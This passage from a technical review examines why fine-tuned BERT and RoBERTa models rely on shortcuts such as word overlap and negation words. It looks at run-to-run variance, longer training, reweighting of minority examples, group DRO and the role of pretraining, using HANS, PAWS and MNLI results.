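If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1, each covariance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. There are 499,500 pairs, so the covariance term is 2 × 499,500 × 0.025 = 24,975, about a hundred times the 250 from the item variances. The standard deviation rises to √(25,225 / 1,000,000), or about 16 points.

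A larger test set doesn't solve this. With 100,000 items, the standard deviation would fall to 0.16 points if the items were independent, but it would stay at about 16 points if the correlation between items were 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of BERT-base's variance comes from individual items and how much comes from items that change together. On MNLI, individual items account for a bit more than half of the variance. On HANS, they alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure was 1.51, so over 99% of the variance comes from items that change together. A map of the correlations between items shows blocks that match the HANS templates.

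The 100 BERT runs allow a similar estimate for a single template. Mean accuracy on its 1,000 swapped pairs was 19%. If results on the pairs were independent, the standard deviation across runs would be at most 1.2 points. It was 17 points, which implies an average correlation between pairs of about 0.19 if all the pairs are equally hard.

Accuracy seems more stable across runs on PAWS, which has real sentences instead of templates. If its 677 pairs were independent, overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points at the scores Tu and colleagues report. Over five seeds, they found standard deviations of 0.8 points for BERT-base, 1.8 for BERT-large and 1.9 for RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-large's was 4.8, well above the limit, but its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs was also unstable. Overall accuracy can hide some variation, though, if runs differ in how often they predict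 "paraphrase".

Nearly all of the spread between runs on HANS would remain with an unlimited supply of similar test items. A run that scores 66% on swapped pairs really is better at them than one that scores 0%, although it may be no better at other constructions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) uses the same decomposition on 1,000 runs of BERT-base fine-tuned on MRPC, another paraphrase dataset. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only 0.21 would remain with unlimited items, so most of the apparent difference between those runs was due to chance on the particular test items.

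### Two low-loss regions

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that training can reach many different solutions with about the same training loss, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea on the same 100 models.

They took two trained models, A and B, and blended their weights. If α is a number between 0 and 1, the blended model has the weights αA + (1 − α)B. At α = 0.5, for instance, every weight is the average of the two originals. They computed the loss of blends at steps of 0.1 on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss along this straight line rises well above that of A and B, there is a barrier between them. At any point on the line,

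barrier = loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α × loss(A) + (1 − α) × loss(B)].

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.40, model B has a loss of 0.44, and the model with their averaged weights has a loss of 0.60. The mean of A's and B's losses is 0.42, so the barrier at the midpoint is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the largest barrier between any two points on the line connecting their weights, then grouped the models by this distance.

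The 100 models fell into two groups, which Juneja and colleagues interpret as separate low-loss regions. Loss barriers were low between models in the same group and tended to be high between models in different groups. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the inconsistent lexical overlap pairs in HANS, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%.

Juneja and colleagues call the two kinds of model "heuristic" and "generalizing", but 30.1% is still well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The larger group also tends to do worse on the inconsistent constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group's models use grammatical structure, but for a different shortcut, whereas the smaller group's models treat sentences more like bags of words.

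The 100 models trained on Quora also fell into two groups, but the groups hardly differed on PAWS, with average F1 scores of 43.6% and 42.4%. Performance on ordinary Quora data predicted a model's group better than performance on PAWS did, so the grouping may have little to do with word overlap.

Later work has used straight-line paths as a sign of shared behaviour in other settings. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) reports no barrier on the straight-line path between a model's English and foreign-language adapters (small sets of added weights) for inference and question answering, but finds one for maths.

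Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the two kinds of BERT model differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on lexical overlap and stitched them together in pairs, feeding the output of one model's lower layers directly into the upper layers of another. They measured each combined model's accuracy on MNLI.

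Stitching two models of the same kind barely reduced accuracy at any layer. Stitching a good model to a bad one was also harmless in the first three quarters of the network, but reduced accuracy sharply after that. Brown and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model build up similar information in the lower layers and use it differently in the last few. This fits the earlier suspicion that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects but doesn't always use the distinction for inference. Another possible reason for the similarity is that fine-tuning changes the lower layers very little, so all the models keep nearly the same ones from pretraining. Because Brown and colleagues tested only the two extremes, their results don't show whether the 80 models in between form two distinct kinds.

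### Does longer training move a run to the other region?

Juneja and colleagues say that longer fine-tuning mostly doesn't move a model from the worse group to the better one. They compared their Quora models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models in the worse group that were close to the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better group, but those near the centre moved further in. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups trap training runs, and that extra training will not move a model out of the worse group if it is firmly inside it.

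This seems to contradict the claim that models abandon the shortcut if training continues, but the evidence is limited. Their runs lasted only three epochs, whereas BERT-base kept improving on HANS until about the tenth in Tu and colleagues' experiments, so a later move is possible. Their training program also normally lowers the learning rate to zero by the end of a run, which alone could make a model settle. They tracked movement only for the Quora models, whose two groups score almost the same on PAWS. They do not report whether the MNLI models moved, although the MNLI regions differ most on word overlap.

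The regions are also not completely separate. Juneja and colleagues found that a curved path can connect an MNLI model that relies on heuristics to one that generalizes, with the ordinary loss staying nearly constant along the way. Training could in principle follow such a path, though nobody has shown that it does.

A run may also be able to improve without changing regions. Within the larger group of MNLI models, accuracy on the inconsistent lexical overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points, so a model could improve considerably without leaving the group. Since 88 of the 100 runs were in this group after three epochs, most of the later gains on HANS probably come from models that were already in it. Longer training could therefore help a typical run even if a few runs stay stuck.

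Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups for RoBERTa. Bandel and colleagues saw their largest gain from longer training with RoBERTa-base on HANS, so two separate regions can't be a general explanation of why longer training helps. Even in BERT, the strong grouping disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the added layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

### What six runs can show

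If one run improves by 15 points on the inconsistent HANS pairs between two epochs, that is weak evidence about the effect of longer training in general. Two of the 100 BERT runs could easily differ by that much after the same number of epochs, and a single run's score also fluctuates between checkpoints.

Medians over six runs vary much less than single runs. With a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, the median of six has a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between two such medians from separate runs has a standard error of about 8, so changes of up to about 16 points could be chance. Bandel and colleagues report gains on the inconsistent pairs of 40 points for BERT-base and BERT-large and 67 for RoBERTa-base. These gains are too large to attribute to chance, unless their runs varied far more than the 100 BERT runs did. RoBERTa-large's gain of 11 points is less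 certain. Bandel and colleagues publish only medians, so readers can't check how many of the six runs improved.

BERT-base's drop to 62% on consistent pairs is also too large to come from the choice of seed, since all 100 three-epoch runs scored at least 93% on those pairs. Differences in software may have contributed to the drop. However, the 100 runs had higher balanced accuracy, averaging 62% compared with 52.8% for the BERT-base model whose score dropped.

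Six runs is more than many studies of larger models use. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds and notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Variation between checkpoints also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a BERT-base checkpoint. They took either the one with the best MNLI accuracy or the one that did best on 80% of HANS, which they then tested on the remaining 20%. The second method raised average HANS accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed (1.57 and 1.51 points), so choosing a better checkpoint did not make up for a poor run.

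Ordinary accuracy is slightly more useful for choosing between finished runs. The 88 BERT models in the better region averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the other 12 averaged 83.9%, so a run with unusually low MNLI accuracy is more likely to be one that relies heavily on overlap. But a half-point difference is a weak signal, and it doesn't show whether a given run would benefit from another epoch. To find that out, researchers need to test several runs at each candidate stopping point on examples where the shortcut fails, and hold out some constructions for the final test.

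## What the training examples that contradict the shortcut contribute

Longer training repeats the same data, so any improvement must come from examples already in the training set. The obvious source is the minority examples, the few pairs that contradict the shortcut. Tu and colleagues tested this by deleting them, and other researchers gave such examples more weight. In some experiments, however, more training on the same examples brought no improvement.

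### Deleting the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues deleted the MNLI non-entailment pairs with the largest share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They fine-tuned several models on the remaining data and tested them on HANS. As a control, they deleted the same number of pairs at random.

Deleting training examples at random left accuracy on HANS about the same. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model, and deleting more of them lowered it further. At the largest deletion, 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored near chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

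Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from rare patterns in the training data, but not from patterns that are missing. The same is probably true of longer training. They describe only one fine-tuning procedure, which runs for 20 epochs. If they also used it when they removed the counterexamples, even very long training leaves a model near chance without them.

However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, 35 times the 727 non-entailments with full overlap. Most of the deleted pairs therefore had at least one word in the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise. Without them, the training data has almost no exceptions to the rule "high overlap means entailment", even with a loose definition of high overlap. The experiment shows that models need some of these 25,000 pairs, but it doesn't show that the 727 are enough.

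### Why PAWS takes more examples than HANS

Longer training helps much more on HANS than on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suspected that the counterexamples PAWS requires are harder to learn from. This would explain why the models they trained directly on each test set quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all 11,990 training pairs.

Quora has only 247 non-paraphrases with identical bags of words, about a fiftieth of that number. Training for 20 epochs shows a model these pairs 20 times but adds no new sentences, which would explain why longer training on Quora helps so little on PAWS.

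PAWS pairs also differ more from one another than HANS pairs do. One PAWS question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", and its partner swaps "poor" and "rich". To see that the meaning changes, a model has to connect each adjective with the right condition. Tu and colleagues found that phrases are nested inside one another to an average depth of 11.4 levels in PAWS and 7.5 in HANS. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were less accurate on PAWS sentences that were longer or more deeply nested.

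The 100% score after training on HANS makes its patterns look easier to learn from MNLI than they are. The held-out HANS pairs come from the same 30 templates as the training pairs, so a model can learn to recognise each template. A model trained on MNLI has to learn from counterexamples that look quite different from the test sentences, and the HANS result doesn't show how many of those it needs.

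### A second phase on forgettable examples

Each additional epoch repeats all the training examples, so the minority examples remain a tiny share of the training data. Raising that share is a more direct approach.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for a way to do this without naming the shortcut in advance. They call a training example forgettable if a model gets it right at some point and wrong later, or never gets it right. Their method has three steps:

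1. Train a weak model on the whole training set for five epochs, and note which examples it gets right each time. One of their weak models ignores word order and represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors.
2. Fine-tune BERT on the whole training set for three epochs.
3. Fine-tune it for three more epochs, at a lower learning rate, on only the examples that were forgettable for the weak model.

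With the bag-of-words model, 63,390 MNLI examples were forgettable, 16% of the training set. The 727 non-entailments with full overlap can make up at most about 1% of them. But among the forgettable examples as a whole, entailments have less overlap on average than non-entailments, the reverse of the usual pattern. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences together. By this measure, the forgettable examples average 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for non-entailments, compared with 0.33 and 0.22 in all of MNLI.

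The second phase raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second phase used 63,390 random training pairs instead, the model reached only 63.6% on HANS. This control shows that the choice of examples matters, but it gives little evidence about much longer training, because three passes over 63,390 pairs amount to only about half an epoch of MNLI.

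Half the HANS pairs are entailments, so a general shift towards answering "no" can't explain the improvement. Rajaee and colleagues tested the same treatment and scored the two labels separately. They also found that scores rose more on non-entailments than they fell on entailments.

But some of the improvement may come from better use of what BERT had already learned. BERT normally predicts entailment when its probability is above 50%, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried other cut-offs. Before the second phase, BERT could tell entailments from non-entailments in HANS to some extent, but only with a very high cut-off. It was overconfident in entailment, giving high probabilities to both kinds of pair, though lower ones to the non-entailments. After the second phase, 50% was the best cut-off. Longer ordinary training might also improve HANS accuracy partly by correcting this overconfidence,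 and accuracy at a single cut-off wouldn't show whether it had.

The forgettable examples are useful only after training on the full set. When trained on only the 63,390 forgettable examples, BERT-base scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. It did even worse when trained on only the 17,748 examples that were forgettable for BERT itself, scoring 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% for the same number of random examples. The pairs that BERT can't learn probably include many with wrong labels.

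On PAWS, the second phase raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, while accuracy on Quora fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. The gain on PAWS is harder to interpret because most of its pairs are non-paraphrases, so a model can raise its score just by answering "non-paraphrase" more often. A model that gave that answer on a random 14% of pairs and "paraphrase" on the rest would score 34.5%, and raising the share to 47% would bring its score to 48.8%. The small loss on Quora makes it unlikely that the model shifted its answers this much on all kinds of pairs, but it could have answered "non-paraphrase" more often on pairs with high word overlap without getting better at judging word order.

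### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also use one model's errors to decide what another should concentrate on. They train a first model briefly and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the whole set, with each listed example repeated λ times. The second model minimises

λ × (sum of losses on listed examples) + (sum of losses on all others).

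On MNLI, the first model trained for two epochs, λ was 6, and the second model trained for up to five epochs.

Their MNLI experiment concerns a different shortcut. Crowdworkers often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" when writing contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" when it sees one of these words in the hypothesis. Dividing the examples by their three labels and by whether they contain such a word gives six groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

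The table shows accuracy after ordinary training. The last column is each group's share of the listed examples divided by its share of the training set.

| Correct label | Negation word in hypothesis | Accuracy | Over-representation in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes | 67.9% | 2.2 |
| Contradiction | No | 77.0% | 1.35 |
| Entailment | Yes | 80.4% | 1.14 |
| Neutral | No | 81.8% | 1.07 |
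| Entailment | No | 86.1% | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | Yes | 94.5% | 0.19 |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, but lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%. The list of training errors it upweighted contained 67.1% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the list, so most of the additional weight went to other errors. These figures imply that the list held about 30% of the training set. Liu and colleagues also chose the settings using validation examples with labelled groups, so someone has to know the shortcut in advance.

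*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) tested the same method against the word-overlap shortcut. The method raised BERT-base's accuracy from 62.4% to 71.8% on HANS and from 33.8% to 52.5% on PAWS, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.1%.

They did better still with their own method, InterpoLL. A small model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right (the majority) and those it gets wrong (the minority). During training, the main model turns each example into a list of numbers, its representation. For a majority example, the method blends in the representation of a random minority example with the same label:

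blend = (1 − λ) × majority + λ × minority,

where λ is now a random number between 0 and 0.5. For instance, if λ is 0.2, then 80% of the blend comes from the majority example. This makes it harder for the model to fit the common examples using only the features they share. Accuracy was 75.6% on HANS and 56.9% on PAWS.

Methods that emphasise misclassified examples can also emphasise mislabelled ones. When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, MNLI accuracy fell to 36.9% with Just Train Twice and 41.8% with ordinary training. Drops this large are hard to believe, because ordinary training reaches about 85% even though over 5% of MNLI's training labels may already be wrong.

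### Learning several tasks together

Tu and colleagues added data from related tasks instead of giving more weight to particular examples. They trained one network on all the datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each, minimising the sum of the datasets' average losses. For natural language inference, they combined MNLI with SNLI, Quora and PAWS, and for paraphrase detection, they combined Quora with MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

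BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%. Almost all of that gain came from the lexical overlap part, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large did not improve on HANS. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa can already learn enough from the minority examples in MNLI. On PAWS, BERT-base improved from 36.1% to 45.9%, and RoBERTa-base from 42.6% to 51.7%.

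They then repeated the paraphrase experiment with BERT-base after deleting 228 fully overlapping non-paraphrases from Quora. (They don't explain why this is fewer than the 247 they counted.) PAWS accuracy fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, whereas deleting 228 random Quora pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Deleting the 727 minority examples from MNLI, here an auxiliary dataset, also had little effect.

This test is much narrower than deleting 6.4% of MNLI. Most of the gain from multi-task learning depended on 228 pairs, about 0.06% of the Quora training set. The additional data seems to have helped BERT-base learn more from these pairs rather than substituting for them.

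The table compares results for BERT-base. For longer training, Tu and colleagues took the starting scores from earlier work. In the other rows, both scores come from the same study.

| Method | Study | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Tu and colleagues | 53.8 → 62.5 | 33.5 → 36.1 |
| Several tasks together | Tu and colleagues | 62.5 → 68.2 | 36.1 → 45.9 |
| Second phase on forgettable examples | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 62.9 → 70.5 | 34.5 → 48.8 |
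| Just Train Twice | Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4 → 71.8 | 33.8 → 52.5 |
| InterpoLL | Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4 → 75.6 | 33.8 → 56.9 |

On PAWS, the other methods gained 10 to 23 points, while longer training gained fewer than 3. On HANS, longer training appears to do about as well as the others, but the starting score used to measure its gain may be too low. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got 62.9% after only three epochs of ordinary training, about the same as Tu and colleagues got after up to 20. A fair comparison would give ordinary training as many updates as each alternative in the same setup. The random control for forgettable examples matches the number of updates only in the second phase.

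### When models fit minority examples but fail on new ones

All these methods assume that learning the counterexamples in the training set helps a model do better on new ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this assumption can fail. They introduced the six negation groups in MNLI and reshuffled the dataset to put more examples from rare groups in the test set. This left 206,175 training pairs, with 1,521 in the smallest group, entailments with a negation word.

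They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little effect on it. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of the group with the highest average loss, however small that group is. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales the updates by these weights.

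Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with each method for 3 and for 20 epochs.

| Method | Epochs | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary | 20 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |

With ordinary training, the model memorised the exceptions to the shortcut. Another 17 epochs raised its accuracy on its worst group's training examples from 78.6% to nearly perfect, but its accuracy on new examples didn't improve.

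Longer training didn't hurt ordinary fine-tuning either, since a difference of 0.3 points is well within chance, but it did remove the benefit of group DRO. Group DRO makes a difference only while the model still has errors to trade off between groups. Once the model fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst group's loss are almost the same goal.

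Early stopping and a penalty on large weights are the two usual ways to prevent memorisation. Strong penalties helped group DRO on two image tasks, but on MNLI they left worst-group accuracy the same or lowered it. Only early stopping worked on MNLI, and only for group DRO.

Showing the model rare groups more often didn't work either. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all six groups equally often, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, against 66.4% for ordinary training in the same comparison. With equal sampling, each pair in the smallest group appears about 23 times in every 206,175 examples, so the model can memorise that group very quickly. Just Train Twice may have done better partly because it used a smaller factor, 6, and applied it to a much broader set of examples.

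Korakakis and colleagues also found that an ordinary model gets most of MNLI's minority examples right only towards the end of training, and that it still scores only 62.4% on HANS. Group DRO reached 72.5% in their tests, so it can help against word overlap as well as negation.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

A pretrained model can do natural language inference without fine-tuning if the task is phrased as a fill-in-the-blank question, or prompt. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) placed a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and had RoBERTa-large fill it with "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral or "no" for contradiction. They then fine-tuned the model on small samples of MNLI in the same format.

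Before fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, it scored 84.3% on MNLI but only 54.8% on HANS. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, median accuracy on non-entailments fell below 10%, while accuracy on entailments rose to 100%. RoBERTa-base and both sizes of BERT also did worse on HANS after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the models rely more on overlap, though they weren't good at judging meaning beforehand either.

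Utama and colleagues also varied the number of epochs while keeping the data fixed, training on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs and on 512 per label for 1 to 9. In both cases, accuracy on HANS non-entailments dropped almost immediately and then leveled off. For the same number of updates, the model trained on the smaller sample did better on HANS. They conclude that whether a model adopts the shortcut depends more on the amount of data than on the number of updates.

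The small samples contain almost nothing that could correct the shortcut. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, 1,536 random MNLI pairs would include about eight full-overlap pairs that support it and one that contradicts it. A sample of 96 pairs would usually include no counterexample. The runs were also short, which left the model little opportunity to recover from the shortcut. Nine epochs on the larger sample amount to 1,728 updates of eight examples each, whereas Bandel and colleagues' models had about 12,270 updates of 32 examples in their first epoch on MNLI.

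Adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values reduced the damage, and the model scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. In this setting, limiting how far fine-tuning changes the model worked better than fine-tuning for longer.

### Do the findings conflict?

The table compares the three experiments that measured the effect of training length. The first two used BERT-base, and the third used RoBERTa-large.

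| | Tu and colleagues | Sagawa and colleagues | Utama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Word overlap | Negation words | Word overlap |
| Minority examples | 727 of 392,702 | 1,521 of 206,175 in the smallest group | About 1 to 3 of 1,536 |
| Training length | 1 to 20 epochs | 3 and 20 epochs | 1 to 9 epochs |
| Measure | HANS accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on MNLI | HANS accuracy, by label |
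| Effect of longer ordinary training | Rises until about epoch 10 | None | Falls early, no recovery |

The results of Tu and colleagues and Utama and colleagues are compatible, because repeating a training set can't teach a model about exceptions that are not in it. Both experiments concern overlap, but Tu and colleagues' training set has hundreds of full-overlap counterexamples, while Utama and colleagues' has a handful at most.

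A shortage of minority examples can't explain why longer training failed to help with negation. Sagawa and colleagues' smallest group has twice as many examples as the 727 minority examples, in a training set about half the size. The group with the lowest accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment is slightly larger than Sagawa and colleagues' smallest group.

Regularisation is also an unlikely explanation. Both experiments used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32. Tu and colleagues added a weak penalty on large weights (0.01), and Sagawa and colleagues found no benefit from a penalty of that strength or higher.

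The tests also differ, since HANS uses artificial sentences and worst-group accuracy is measured on ordinary MNLI pairs. But in Tu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on held-out MNLI non-entailments with high overlap also kept improving until about epoch 10. So longer training helped with overlap even on a test similar to the one where it didn't help with negation.

BERT relies less on negation words than on lexical overlap. After ordinary training, it is right on 67.9% of neutral pairs with a negation word and 81.8% of those without one. The 14-point difference is a rough estimate of how much negation words lower its accuracy. In the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, BERT was right on only 28% of inconsistent lexical overlap pairs after three epochs, which leaves much more room for improvement.

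The exceptions may also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Many sentences in which overlap misleads a model share a pattern, such as two nouns swapping roles, so what the model learns from one can apply to another. For a neutral pair with a negation word, the model has to decide whether the premise rules out the hypothesis, and the answer may depend on details that don't recur in other pairs. BERT does better on its worst group when trained with group DRO (77.7%), but perhaps partly because it predicts "contradiction" less readily when a negation word is present.

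This explanation is plausible but untested. Measuring both shortcuts at every epoch of the same run would distinguish it from the effects of differences in data and software.

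## Comparisons across model sizes, pretraining and current large models

Longer fine-tuning helps some models far more than others. Balanced accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS rose by 33 points between one epoch and six for RoBERTa-base, but by only 2 for BERT-base. Both models have the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same MNLI pairs, so the difference probably comes from their pretraining.

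### Model size at equal training length

After one epoch on MNLI, RoBERTa-large has a HEUR score of 18.4 on HANS, while RoBERTa-base has 89.7. After six epochs, the base model's score falls to 21.2, still slightly worse than the large model's after one. Balanced accuracy is also higher for the large model after one epoch (90.6%) than for the base model after six (87.4%). The large model has about three times as many weights, and computation per epoch grows roughly in proportion, so one epoch of the large model takes about half as much computation as six epochs of the base model.

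The table shows how much balanced accuracy on HANS rises when a better pretrained model replaces a weaker one at the same training length. The gains are calculated from the medians that Bandel and colleagues published.

| Replacement | After one epoch | After six epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base → BERT-large | +9 points | +23 points |
| RoBERTa-base → RoBERTa-large | +36 points | +9 points |
| BERT-base → RoBERTa-base | +4 points | +35 points |
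| BERT-large → RoBERTa-large | +31 points | +21 points |

How much of these gains comes from the model and how much from longer training can depend on which change is made first. RoBERTa-large after six epochs is 41 points better than RoBERTa-base after one. Switching to the large model first gains 36 points, and the additional epochs then add 5. Training the base model for longer first gains 33 points, and switching then adds 9. The order hardly matters when starting from BERT-base, which is 46 points behind RoBERTa-large after six epochs. The choice of model accounts for at least 40 of those points in either order.

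Better pretraining may let a model learn to tell HANS pairs apart in fewer epochs, which is consistent with all four rows. RoBERTa-large has nearly finished learning to do this after one epoch, RoBERTa-base needs several, and BERT-base has barely started after six.

Bandel and colleagues write that larger models do consistently better on these tests. In two of their PAWS comparisons, however, the larger model has a higher, and therefore worse, HEUR score: 74.5 for ELECTRA-large against 71.8 for ELECTRA-base after one epoch, and 70.9 for RoBERTa-large against 68.2 for RoBERTa-base after six. In both cases the larger model is more accurate on consistent and inconsistent examples, but its lead is bigger on the consistent ones, which raises its HEUR. The larger model has higher balanced accuracy in every PAWS comparison. ELECTRA-large's balanced accuracy after one epoch (61.2%) is close to ELECTRA-base's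 after six (62.3%).

### The perplexity test

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models do better because pretraining has made them better at handling rare cases, which would help them learn from the minority examples. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written in June 2022, after the models' pretraining. They used three versions of GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable each sentence was, then labeled the top fifth "probable" and the bottom fifth "improbable".

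They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predict the words in each group. For a sentence of n words, a program masks each word in turn and records the probability P(i) that the model gives to the correct word. The sentence's perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(i)).

A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 1/2.5, or 40%, for the correct word. Lower is better, and a perfect model would score 1. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign and the division by n, but its figures make sense only with both.)

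| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences | Balanced accuracy on HANS after six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 | 50.2% |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 | 49.5% |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 | 52.3% |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 | 96.0% |

Moving from the base to the large model reduces perplexity on improbable sentences by 15% for BERT and 33% for RoBERTa, but on probable sentences by only 4% and 8%.

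Part of this contrast comes from the scale. Perplexity can't go below 1, so a model at 2.5 has little room to improve. If we compare average −log P instead, BERT improves by about 7% on improbable sentences and 4% on probable ones, and RoBERTa improves by 15% and 10%. The difference remains but is much smaller. Rounding also matters, since a fall from 2.5 to 2.4 could be anything from almost nothing to 8%.

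Perplexity on improbable sentences is even more weakly linked to accuracy on HANS. From BERT-tiny to BERT-base, this perplexity falls from 75.6 to 11.2, but balanced accuracy on HANS stays close to 50%. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have nearly the same perplexity on improbable sentences, yet RoBERTa-large scores 21 points higher on HANS. RoBERTa-base has higher perplexity on improbable sentences than BERT-base but scores 35 points higher on HANS. Perplexity comparisons between BERT and RoBERTa are only rough, because the two families split words into different pieces.

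Even a close correlation would not show that skill with improbable sentences causes the improvement. Larger models are better at many things, including grammar, and any of these could help on HANS. An improbable sentence also differs from a minority example. "The doctors visited the lawyer" is an ordinary sentence, and only its pairing with "The lawyer visited the doctors" and the label "non-entailment" is rare in MNLI. To test the proposed cause, researchers would have to change what a model learns in pretraining, keep its size fixed, and count how many minority examples it then needs.

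### What pretraining contributes

Tu and colleagues trained a BERT-base network on MNLI without pretraining, starting from random weights, with the same limit of 20 epochs as their other models. It scored 49.9% on HANS, about what guessing would give, while the pretrained version scored 62.5%. Long training on MNLI therefore isn't enough by itself to beat guessing on HANS.

The network without pretraining reached only 67.9% on MNLI, so its failure on HANS might just mean it had not learned the task well. But ESIM, an older model that also lacked pretraining, reached 78.1% on MNLI in earlier work and still scored 49.1% on HANS.

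More pretraining text seems to help at least as much as a larger network. In the same experiments, RoBERTa-base scored 74.1% on HANS and BERT-large scored 71.4%, although RoBERTa-base has about a third as many weights. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. RoBERTa's pretraining also differed from BERT's in other ways, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap. On PAWS, none of the four pretrained models did clearly better than the network without pretraining.

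Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining text more systematically. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

They fine-tuned each model on artificial yes/no tasks that two different rules can solve. In one task, every "yes" sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the "no" sentences have neither property. A model can learn a linguistic rule about the main verb or a surface rule about one word, and both give perfect training accuracy. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb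 ending in "-ing" but no "the". Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gives 20 such tasks.

The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule, so it is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one that follows neither. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. The table shows how many counterexamples were needed before the models began to follow the linguistic rule more often than the surface rule.

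| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1%, the highest share tested |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Often none, though the surface rule still won much of the time |

In separate control tasks, where only one rule worked, most of the models learned the linguistic features. Even models with little pretraining could usually tell whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but they preferred the surface rule when both rules fitted the data. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to recognise linguistic features long before it learns to prefer them.

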